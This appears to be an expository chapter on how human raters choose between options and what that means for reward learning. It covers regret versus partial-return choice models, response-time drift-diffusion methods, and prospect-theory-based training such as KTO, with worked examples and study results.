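A person comparing two clips of a robot can judge what happened in them or how well the robot acted. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge what happened, and instructed their raters to do so. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that people attend more to the quality of the decisions, and they tested a choice model based on regret. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream choice models for clips.

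### A car and a wall

The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards in it. Regret also depends on where the clip starts and ends. Let V be the value of a state, the highest return that anyone could expect to collect from there on. If chance plays no part, then

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

The part in brackets is the best total still possible once the clip is over, so regret measures how much the actions in the clip have cost. It is zero if every action was the best available. The choice model is the usual logistic formula, with the lower regret now more likely to win:

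P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A)))

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts in a safe position and drives toward the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but only scrapes the wall. Suppose a scrape loses 5 points and a crash loses 100.

| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
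|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 99% of people would choose the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet, while the regret model predicts that nearly everyone would choose the escape.

The models can also disagree about uneventful clips. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. But each step away from the goal loses the robot 2 points, one for the step and one for undoing it. The clip that leads away therefore has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the other one. The partial-return model has the same problem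 with chess and football, where nearly every clip of a game ends before anyone has won.

The two models make identical predictions if both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Showing raters whole trips from the kitchen to the armchair would therefore avoid having to choose between the models, but raters would take much longer to judge them.

Where chance does matter, the regret model compares each action with the best one before anyone knows how it will turn out:

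regret = sum over the clip of [V(state) − Q(state, action)]

Q is again the expected return from taking an action and then behaving optimally. Buying a lottery ticket that costs more than it returns on average is a bad decision under this formula, even if the ticket wins.

### What perfect choices can reveal

Knox and colleagues used a lottery to prove that choices by partial return can leave out the information a robot needs most. The robot can play safe and get 0 points, or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. It should gamble if the prize is 11 points, because it would gain half a point on average, but play safe if the prize is 9, because gambling would lose half a point on average.

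Now suppose people compare clips of a win, a loss and a safe choice, and never make a mistake.

| Prize | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Gamble | Win, safe, loss | Win and loss tie, then safe |
| 9 | Play safe | Win, safe, loss | Safe, then win and loss tie |

The rankings by partial return are the same in both rows, so they can't show whether the robot should gamble, however many we collect. The rankings by regret show this immediately, but a person who judged only by regret would never reveal that winning is better than losing.

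With enough data, a program could work out the prize from how often people make mistakes. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, they will wrongly choose the safe clip over the win about 17 times in a million when the prize is 11, and 123 times in a million when it is 9. But this works only if errors follow the formula precisely, and Knox and colleagues think an algorithm should not have to rely on that.

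In theory, if people choose between clips by regret, their choices always contain enough information to find the best policy. Regret cannot fall below zero, and only clips made up entirely of best actions reach zero. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, the program can find the clips that never rank below any other, and these contain every best action in every situation. The proof holds however people make mistakes, as long as they choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time. In practice, no dataset covers every pair.

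A more practical problem is that the partial-return model predicts the same choices between clips of equal length when a constant is added to every reward, so those choices cannot determine the constant. In the task where each step loses 1 point, adding 2 to every reward makes each step gain 1 point. A robot trained on the new rewards will avoid the goal forever, because reaching it would stop the robot from gaining points. The regret model predicts different choices under the two reward functions, because entering the goal is a bad decision under the new rewards. If people favour clips that approach the goal, the regret model rules out the new rewards.

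### Deliveries on a grid

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10×10 grid. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the trip. It loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. The researchers presented the points as dollars, let participants drive the van on practice maps, and then asked each participant to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long. Because the researchers had taught participants the reward function, they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret.

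The researchers collected data from 143 people but excluded 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had chosen a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it did not. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 choices. These exclusions probably favoured the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise good decisions. However, the researchers had designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to work out, which probably worked against the model.

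The table shows how well each model predicted the choices. The last column converts the cross-entropy loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the person's choice.

| Choice model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Regret with adjustable weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts better than partial return, but not by much, and all the models leave most of the variation unexplained.

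The model in the last row has a separate weight for each of the three parts of the regret formula. Pure regret weights partial return at 1, V(end) at 1 and V(start) at −1, but the best-fitting weights were 1, 0.94 and −0.53. People therefore gave almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half to where it started, so a van that started close to its destination got some credit for that position as well as for its driving.

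Knox and colleagues also tried adding to the models a fixed chance that a person answers at random, which Christiano and colleagues had set at 10%. This did not improve any model's predictions.

To test whether better predictions lead to better policies, the researchers divided the choices into sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set under each model, and calculated the best policy for it. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, defined as a score of at least 0.9, where 0 is moving at random and 1 is perfect. With between 18 and 90 choices, the regret model did so more often.

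These results include a second batch of data that the researchers gathered only to help the partial-return model. With just the 1,437 choices from the first batch, the regret model led to a score of 0.999 and the partial-return model to −12.7, far worse than moving at random. Many pairs in the second batch contained a clip in which the van finished its trip after one or two moves. A constant added to every move adds less to such a clip than to one with three moves, so it no longer cancels out. When the researchers removed only these pairs from the full dataset, the partial-return model's score fell to −12.7 again.

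The first half of the two-way claim needs comparisons like this one, which uses real people and the same data and changes only the choice model. But the regret model has two separate advantages here. It describes people slightly better, and it is not affected by the undetermined constant. The constant caused the collapse to −12.7, which a few hundred well-chosen pairs repaired. After the repair, the regret model's remaining advantage was mostly that it needed less data.

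Knox and colleagues separately measured how informative each kind of choice is, using simulations on 100 random grids. Each model learned from choices generated by its own formula, so its assumptions about the rater were correct. With 30 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 grids and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 choices, the figures were 96 and 91. So even if people judged exactly as the partial-return model assumes, their choices would be somewhat less informative than choices based on regret.

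The regret model is also harder to use. To calculate the regret of a clip, a program has to work out the best possible behaviour, which changes whenever the program adjusts its guess about the reward function. In the delivery game, the researchers approximated this behaviour with 70 policies prepared in advance. That is practical on a small grid with six reward features, but much harder for a walking robot.

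### Why the usual method works anyway

If people judge by regret, it seems surprising that systems built on partial return learned backflips and Atari games. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The partial return and regret models both add up one number for each action in a clip, and the program fits numbers that explain people's choices. If people judge by regret, the fitted numbers are advantages, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one, rather than rewards.

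In the task where every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A policy trained on these advantages as if they were rewards still learns to walk to the goal, because the highest possible total is zero and only the best actions avoid a loss. It even learns faster, since each step is scored immediately on whether it was right. Mistaking advantages for rewards therefore does little harm as long as the best action in every state scores zero.

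Fitted numbers are rarely so exact. If they are all 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 points and a step back loses only half a point. A robot can then gain a point each time it steps forward and back, so it never reaches the goal. If the numbers are too low, it may end the task as quickly as possible, whether or not that is a good idea. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared training on the fitted numbers with taking the action that has the highest number in each state. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference went the way they had predicted from whether the robot could gain points by going in circles.

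If people do judge by regret, simply taking the highest-scoring action is therefore the better method. It needs no reinforcement learning, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest.

### From clips straight to a policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, went a step further and removed the separate table of advantages. They started from a result in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The best policy in that setting satisfies

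advantage(state, action) = α · ln π(action | state)

where π is the probability that the policy takes the action and α sets the size of the bonus. Putting this into the regret model gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h(A) − h(B))), where h(clip) = α · Σ γᵗ · ln π(actionₜ | stateₜ)

When α and γ both equal 1, this is Luce's rule, with the value of a clip being the probability that the policy would take all the actions in it. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the two in clip B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 80%. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The undetermined constant disappears because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1.

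Direct preference optimization, which does the same for language models, is the special case in which each clip contains a single action and both clips start from the same state. The two derivations begin with different assumptions about people but lead to the same kind of training.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. When it received object positions, the method beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks, even with only one comparison per clip. When it learned from images with equally few comparisons, it did about as well as a rival method that first learned a reward function. It used about a quarter of the rival's parameters and trained in 10 hours instead of 16.5. But a program generated all the answers from an estimate of regret, so these tests show how well the method works when people judge exactly as it assumes.

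Hejna and colleagues also tested the method with 100 or 500 choices that real people made about simulated walking and hopping robots. The method scored 109 on one hopping dataset, where the rival scored 89, but only 48 on one walking dataset, where the rival scored 72. They suspect that the walking data did not follow the regret model, because a single person had labelled it using a rule planned in advance.

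That explanation may be right, and it shows that a choice model that describes people well in one project can fail in another where raters follow different instructions about how to judge.

### Changing the people to fit the model

The usual response to a bad fit is to improve the choice model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the opposite, which was to get people to answer in the way the model assumes. They did not try to change what people wanted, only how they turned it into answers. They used the delivery game again and tested three interventions, each in one version for partial return and another for regret:

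- They displayed the partial return or the regret of each clip while people compared them.
- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

A system in ordinary use could not display these quantities, because calculating them requires already knowing the reward function. The researchers included this intervention to find out how far people could be influenced in principle.

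The next table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with each model, first for a control group and then for the group that the researchers had tried to influence towards that model.

| Intervention | Partial return, control | Partial return, influenced | Regret, control | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 49% | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
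| Training, then a new game | 60% | 86% | 73% | 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

In all four control groups, more choices agreed with regret than with partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points, which supports the original finding with new participants. The trained participants also rated how much they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average rating was 6.3 among those who had learned to judge by regret and 4.2 among those who had learned to judge by partial return.

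People moved a long way towards partial return, perhaps because they started further from it. Changing a few words in the question moved them by 10 points. Christiano and colleagues had given their raters a similar instruction, which may have made their choice model more accurate.

Training in regret did not carry over to a new game. After their lessons with the van, participants learned to steer a spaceship among asteroids, with different rewards, and then compared clips of the new game. The preferences of those who had learned partial return followed it closely, but those who had learned regret agreed with the regret model no more than the control group did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to mental fatigue, since regret takes more effort to calculate. These participants did report more difficulty focusing, though their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant very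 difficult. The control group's agreement with the regret model was also already 73%, which left less room for improvement.

Closer agreement with the choice model did not guarantee a better policy. People trained to judge by partial return agreed with that model much more often than the control group did, yet the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse. The undetermined constant was probably the cause again, since this dataset contained few clips that ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of such clips greatly improved the results. In the spaceship game, training people to judge by regret led to better reward functions, although it had not measurably changed how well the regret model described their choices.

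All the experiments except the one that displayed the quantities had only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests count individual answers, even though 50 answers from one person are not independent. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group for failing the comprehension checks, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. The two groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

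The approach also puts knowledge of people to a different use. Psychologists have long experience with survey design, which includes finding a wording that most raters understand in the same way. Such a wording can improve a system that still uses the simplest choice model. Raters who follow the partial-return rule would favour the car heading for the wall. That would do no harm if other clips showed the crash, because a policy trained on the learned rewards can learn that heading for the wall leads to the crash. A mismatch between the rule the program assumes and the rule the raters follow would be dangerous.

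### Prospects or decisions

The delivery game cannot show whether people judge decisions rather than outcomes. The result of a move never depends on chance, so regret equals the amount by which the van's prospects got worse during the clip. A person who cared only about where the van ended up, compared with where it might have been, would make the same choices as one who judged the driver's skill. The study shows that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but not that they ignore luck.

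To distinguish judging outcomes from judging decisions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used a version of the game in which the van could enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. Only a van far from its destination should take the risk. In the control group of ten people, 66% of choices matched the regret model, which ignores luck, and 68% matched a model that includes it. The difference is too small to show which one people were judging.

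Questions meant to steer people towards one model or the other had no significant effect in the intended direction. Agreement with the regret model even fell to 61% among people asked which path reflected better decision-making. A question about prospects unintentionally made choices fit the regret model significantly better, as measured by loss. Wording matters, but the researchers cannot yet predict in which direction it will shift choices.

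The regret model also requires people to know, at least roughly, what the best action would have been. That is reasonable for a van on a small map, but much less so for a surgical robot or a chess position, where a beginner might mistake a good sacrifice for a blunder. The program would then learn the beginner's misconception as if it were a preference.

Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy address this in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) with a model that allows people to be wrong about the future. They assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return:

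bootstrapped return = partial return + the person's own estimate of V(end)

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula. A beginner who thinks that losing a queen always loses the game will give a low score to a clip that ends with a queen sacrifice, however good the position is. Marklund and Van Roy show that a program can use such choices to work out what people want, whatever those people believe about the future. In theory, that would remove the need for expert raters.

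*SP3O* (2026) proposes a middle ground between partial return and regret. It assumes that raters understand how the policy they are watching will behave, but not what the best policy would do. This assumption is weaker than the one regret requires, and it might well hold for people who have watched many clips of the same robot.

### Single replies and longer conversations

In most chat assistant training so far, the dispute makes no practical difference, because raters compare two replies to the same prompt and the program treats each reply as the end of the task. Suppose the replies are worth 3 and 1 points and the best possible reply would be worth 4. The partial returns are 3 and 1, and the regrets are 1 and 3. The difference is 2 either way, so both models predict that 88% of raters will choose the better reply, and both lead to the same training.

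Knox and colleagues still prefer the regret interpretation, because real conversations continue after each reply. A clarifying question gives no answer yet, but may lead to a much better conversation. Developers usually train an assistant as if each reply ended the conversation, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. If raters judged only a reply's immediate reward, this training would teach the assistant to neglect the rest of the conversation. If they judge by regret, their choices already account for the reply's later consequences, so setting γ to zero does no harm.

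That is a more coherent account of why the standard method works, but it is not evidence that people who rate chatbots think this way. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they do, because people compare a reply with better ones they can imagine, and it derives a training method from that assumption. The delivery studies cannot confirm the assumption, because their participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map.

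The models would predict different preferences if raters compared excerpts from long conversations, or from tasks in which an assistant takes many steps. A rater might see one assistant spend ten steps checking a plan while another hurries towards a mistake that the excerpt does not show. This resembles the example of the car and the wall, except that the rater may not be able to foresee the mistake.

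## Using how long people take to choose

A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. Someone who takes an apple instead of a pear may like apples slightly better or may detest pears. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one option over the other. But people who rate chatbots usually see each pair of replies only once, so the estimate has to rely on their answers about other replies.

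How consistently people choose also reveals little when their preferences are strong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop that shows customers one product at a time. Customers skip almost everything, so their choices hardly show which products they came close to buying. But they may have skipped some immediately and hesitated over others. Psychologists have long treated hesitation as a sign of a close decision, and several papers since 2024 have used it to learn rewards.

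### How evidence turns into a choice

The standard account of hesitation is the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to work by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff in 1978. In this model, a person gathers evidence about two options, A and B, until they have enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero, and the person chooses A if it reaches an upper boundary, +a, or B if it reaches a lower boundary, −a. It drifts by an average of v per second, where v is the difference in reward between A and B. It also varies randomly, with a variance of 1 per second, so it sometimes reaches the wrong boundary.

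The noise averages zero. At the moment of decision, the average evidence is therefore the drift multiplied by the average time. But the evidence at that moment is always +a or −a, so if A counts as +1 and B as −1, its average is also a times the average choice. Hence

a × mean choice = v × mean time, or mean choice / mean time = v / a

The mean choice itself follows from the quantity e^(−2v × evidence). In a short time s, the evidence changes by an amount with mean vs and variance s. This multiplies the expected value of the quantity by e^(−2v²s + 2v²s), which is 1. The quantity starts at 1, so its average is still 1 when the person decides. If p is the probability of choosing A, then

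p·e^(−2av) + (1 − p)·e^(2av) = 1

The solution is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward difference of 2av. The mean choice is p − (1 − p), which simplifies to tanh(av), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Putting this into the first equation gives

mean time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

The table shows what this means when a is 1.

| Comparison | Drift | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time |
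|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.2 | 60% | 0.197 | 0.99 s |
| Hard | 0.4 | 69% | 0.380 | 0.95 s |
| Easy | 2 | 98% | 0.964 | 0.48 s |
| Very easy | 4 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.25 s |

Doubling the drift noticeably changes people's choices in the hard comparisons but hardly affects their times, while in the easy ones it halves the time but barely changes the choices. Twenty answers would all favour A with a probability of 70% at a drift of 2 and 99% at a drift of 4, so a unanimous result is poor evidence of which drift is right. The average of the twenty times would usually show which is right, but a single time would not, because the standard deviation is 0.32 seconds at a drift of 2.

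Response times can also separate caution (the boundary, a) from strength of preference (the drift, v). Someone with a boundary of 2 and a drift of 1 chooses A as often as someone with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 2, but takes 1.9 seconds on average instead of 0.5. Choices alone determine only the product av. Combining them with response times also gives the ratio v/a, so a program can work out both numbers and avoid mistaking an incautious person with a strong preference for an indifferent one.

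Scientists still dispute whether brain areas accumulate evidence. Ho and Griffiths mention results that seemed to show that they do, along with work that questions those results. For reward learning, it is enough if stronger preferences reliably lead to faster answers.

### What hesitation reveals

In many experiments, people answer faster when the options differ more in value to them. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* found this in social decisions, even under time pressure. The link was much weaker when participants had to wait ten seconds before answering. Many had probably made up their minds during the wait, so the recorded time no longer measured how long they took to decide.

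People also use hesitation to understand each other. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* reports that observers can work out how much someone cares about others from how long they take to decide, without seeing what they chose. Suppose a woman is asked several times whether to keep a dollar or let a stranger have a different amount, which varies each time. If she answers at once when the stranger would get 50 cents or $20 but hesitates at $3, then a dollar for herself is probably worth about as much to her as $3 for the stranger. To infer this, the observer only has to assume that she likes both getting money herself and the stranger getting it.

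Response times can show that a person prefers the option she chooses less often. Suppose her mood varies, so that she slightly prefers A on 60% of days and strongly prefers B on the other 40%. She may value B more on average, and her slow choices of A and quick choices of B would reveal this. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can reveal preferences without any assumption about how the noise in people's choices is distributed, whereas the Bradley–Terry model has to assume a particular distribution.

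### Learning from quick answers

Li and colleagues built a program to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. For each question, it divides the average choice by the average time, then uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature of an option matters. They compared it with a program that fits a logistic regression to the choices alone.

They tested both on data from three experiments with food, which had 42, 31 and 39 participants. The program that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often in all three. Asking mainly about close comparisons, an obvious remedy for uninformative choices, did worse than either. Such questions take people longest to answer, and the program can't identify them in advance. However, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated the answers from it. The tests therefore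 show how much response times help if people follow the model.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used real answers. Their method doesn't need repeated questions. For each answer, it computes

loss = time × g² / 2 − choice × g

where g is the ratio of mean choice to mean time that the model predicts for that question. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when g is correct. They applied it to an experiment in which 100 people each chose about 141 times between a smaller sum immediately and $10 later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. With choices alone, the model got 7.54% wrong, and with times as well, 6.27%. That is roughly 3 mistakes in 40 questions compared with 2.5.

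This is a fair comparison with real people. The formula for the choices stayed the same, and psychology contributed the idea of also recording how long people take to choose, along with a way to interpret those times. However, the gain is small, and it is in predicting choices, not in training a machine that does more of what people want.

The fitted model was less accurate about the times themselves. About 95% of the times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, which Echenique and colleagues count as a success. If the model had predicted the spread correctly, no more than about 85% should have fallen that close, which suggests the model exaggerates how much people's times vary.

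For almost 90% of participants, adding response times raised the estimated discount factor, which means they appeared more patient. Economists who estimate patience from choices alone may therefore slightly underestimate it.

### Reward models and mixed groups

Reward models for images or text are neural networks, and each comparison usually appears only once in the data. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train one network to predict the average response time for each comparison and fit a rough reward model to the choices. They then train the final reward model with a loss designed so that small errors in the predicted times almost cancel out. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as the rewards get larger, and that it grows far more slowly when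 response times are included.

In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons and a boundary of 1.5, using response times cut the reward model's mean squared error from 18.4 to 9.8. The loss from picking the worse of two options fell much less, by about 18%, since a program can often pick the better option without accurately estimating how much better it is. Sawarni and colleagues also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the times in that test too.

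Response times may be most valuable when raters disagree. In the earlier example of the college-admissions assistant, a standard reward model gives a higher score to answers that leave out the grant, because 80% of students lose 1 point when the assistant mentions it, even though the other 20% gain 10. But the students who gain 10 points would answer much faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use this difference in speed when each rater is anonymous and answers only once.

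Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't work for such a group. With a boundary of 1, it gives −0.65 in this example, although the true average gain is 1.2 points, because the slower majority dominates both averages. The researchers instead derive a weight for each answer from the time it took. The weight is about 3 for an answer after a quarter of a second, 1 after half a second, and 0.16 after a full second. The average of the weighted choices approaches 1.2 as answers accumulate.

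They tried this on the choices between money now and $10 later, without telling the program who had given which answer. They wanted to recover the group's average trade-off between money and delay, expressed as a direction in a two-dimensional space. With 5,000 answers, the estimate was off by about 3.6 degrees when it used response times as well as choices, and by about 6.5 degrees when it used choices alone. Both estimates were close to the true direction, so this group was not a hard test.

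The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, and it relies heavily on the fastest answers. In paid work, some of the fastest answers come from people who click without reading, and the program would treat these as their strongest preferences.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a related result about models that adapt to a new person from a few examples. Such a model can adapt correctly to every possible set of preferences if it is given both choices and response times, but not if it is given choices alone. The proof assumes that several raters share each set of preferences.

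### When raters have to read

Choosing a snack takes a second or two and requires hardly any reading. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested whether response times also help with chatbots, using a method that makes weaker assumptions. It compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those one rater made between texts of similar length. Within each group, it assumes that faster answers reflect larger differences in reward, but it makes no assumption about how much larger.

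Their simulations show why the grouping matters. The table gives the percentage of new choices each method predicted correctly when the simulated answers had no random noise.

| Method | Everyone equally fast | Different speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 77% | 78% |
| One fixed link between time and strength | 83% | 64% |
| Ranking times within groups | 82% | 82% |

A method that treated slow raters as indifferent did much worse than one that ignored response times. Ranking within groups avoided this problem. Across three kinds of simulated data, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the choice-only method. With the noisier times from a drift-diffusion model, its advantage on the full data shrank to 1.4 percentage points.

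The researchers then tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot replies. Even after they grouped the comparisons by rater and text length, response times were not a useful signal of how strong a preference was. Agreement between raters was much more useful. Using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs of replies to match the standard method. However, measuring agreement took four human answers for each pair, so the number of answers needed did not fall by 30%.

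Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times failed because raters also had to judge several separate qualities and justify their choices before the clock stopped. A simpler task would remove that problem, but raters would still have to read the replies. Li and colleagues estimated that people in the food experiments took about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on average to perceive the options. At 240 words a minute, reading two replies of 300 words each takes two and a half minutes, and a 10% change in reading speed changes that by about 15 seconds. This variation could easily hide the time needed to decide.

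Timing people only after they finish reading may not help, because they form an opinion as they read. Like the participants who had to wait ten seconds, many would already have decided. Researchers could record when raters scroll or where they look, but collecting the times would then take extra work.

Longer times are also harder to interpret. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* warns that the exact length of a slow decision may reflect many influences on how people deliberate. It discusses a study which found that people who shared money fairly decided faster, and which concluded that fairness might be more intuitive. Critics objected to inferring a mental process directly from a response time. The fair participants may simply have had a stronger preference. A rater who spends five minutes on a comparison may find the options close, may be checking a fact, or may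 have taken a break.

Echenique and colleagues point out that standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet record response times, and argue that developers should start recording them. If developers also used the times to decide how much each answer counts, raters who knew this could gain influence by answering faster, while slow readers would lose influence. In the grant example, if a student stood to gain 10 points but needed two seconds to read the question, their answer would count for almost nothing.

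## Putting human perception of probability into training

When people choose between options with uncertain outcomes, they systematically depart from the choice with the best average outcome. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described these departures in prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and extended in 1992. Two methods for training language models borrow from the theory. KTO uses its account of gains and losses, and humanline uses its account of how people perceive probability.

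### Prospect theory

According to the theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected. An employee who expected a $1,000 bonus and gets $600 may feel that they have lost $400. The value function turns an outcome z into its felt value, where z₀ is the reference point:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains

v(z) = −λ · (z₀ − z)^α for losses

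In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with money, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With these parameters, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. This greater sensitivity to losses is called loss aversion. Because α is less than 1, a gain of $200 has a value of 106, less than twice the value of a $100 gain.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. It pays $60 on average, but most people would trade it for a much smaller sum. With the median value function, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5, or about 20, which is also the value of $30 for certain.

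The second part of the theory is the probability-weighting function, which describes how likely an outcome feels. For gains, it starts from the chance a of doing at least that well:

w(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, people perceive probabilities correctly. For most people γ is between 0 and 1, so small chances feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. With γ = 0.6, for example, a chance of 1% feels like 6% and a chance of 80% feels like 60%.

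Suppose the gamble now offers a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100. The chance of winning at least $50 is 0.8, and the chance of winning $100 is 0.2. Liu and colleagues assume a person perceives these chances as 0.8 and 0.3. The $100 prize then gets a weight of 0.3 and the $50 prize gets the remaining 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the extreme outcome gains weight and the moderate one loses some. These round numbers are only illustrative, but the formula with γ = 0.6 gives the $100 prize a weight of 0.26 and the $50 prize 0.34, so the moderate prize loses even more.

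### KTO and the value function

Direct preference optimization needs two responses to the same prompt and a person's choice between them. Companies often have simpler data, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a method designed for such labels.

In place of dollars, the method measures each response by r = ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), where π is again the model in training and ρ the starting model. If training has doubled the probability of a response, r is 0.69. The values of good and bad responses are

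value of a good response = λ₁ · σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad response = λ₂ · σ(β(z₀ − r))

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own responses, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Training adjusts the model to make the average value as high as possible.

With β = 0.1, z₀ = 5 and λ₁ = 1, a good response with r = 5 has a value of 0.5, and one with r = 15 has a value of 0.73. A general drift away from the starting model adds little value, because it also raises z₀. To increase the value, training has to make good responses more probable relative to the model's other responses.

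Calculating z₀ exactly would require the model to keep generating new responses. The program instead pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt and averages r over these mismatched pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they split each pair of responses into one good and one bad example. KTO did as well or better at every size. In 214 comparisons for each method, human judges preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's own answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for direct preference optimization.

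The researchers also changed parts of the formula to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training method | School mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
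| KTO with a curve like that of direct preference optimization | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line as the value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad labels counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good labels counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the S-shaped curve both helped, but loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, did not. KTO gives good and bad labels equal weight by default. The version closest to the human λ of 2.25, which counted bad labels double, did much worse on both tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good labels 1 to 1.5 times as much weight as bad ones, after adjusting for the number of each. They suggest that giving bad labels more weight might suit tasks such as preventing toxic text.

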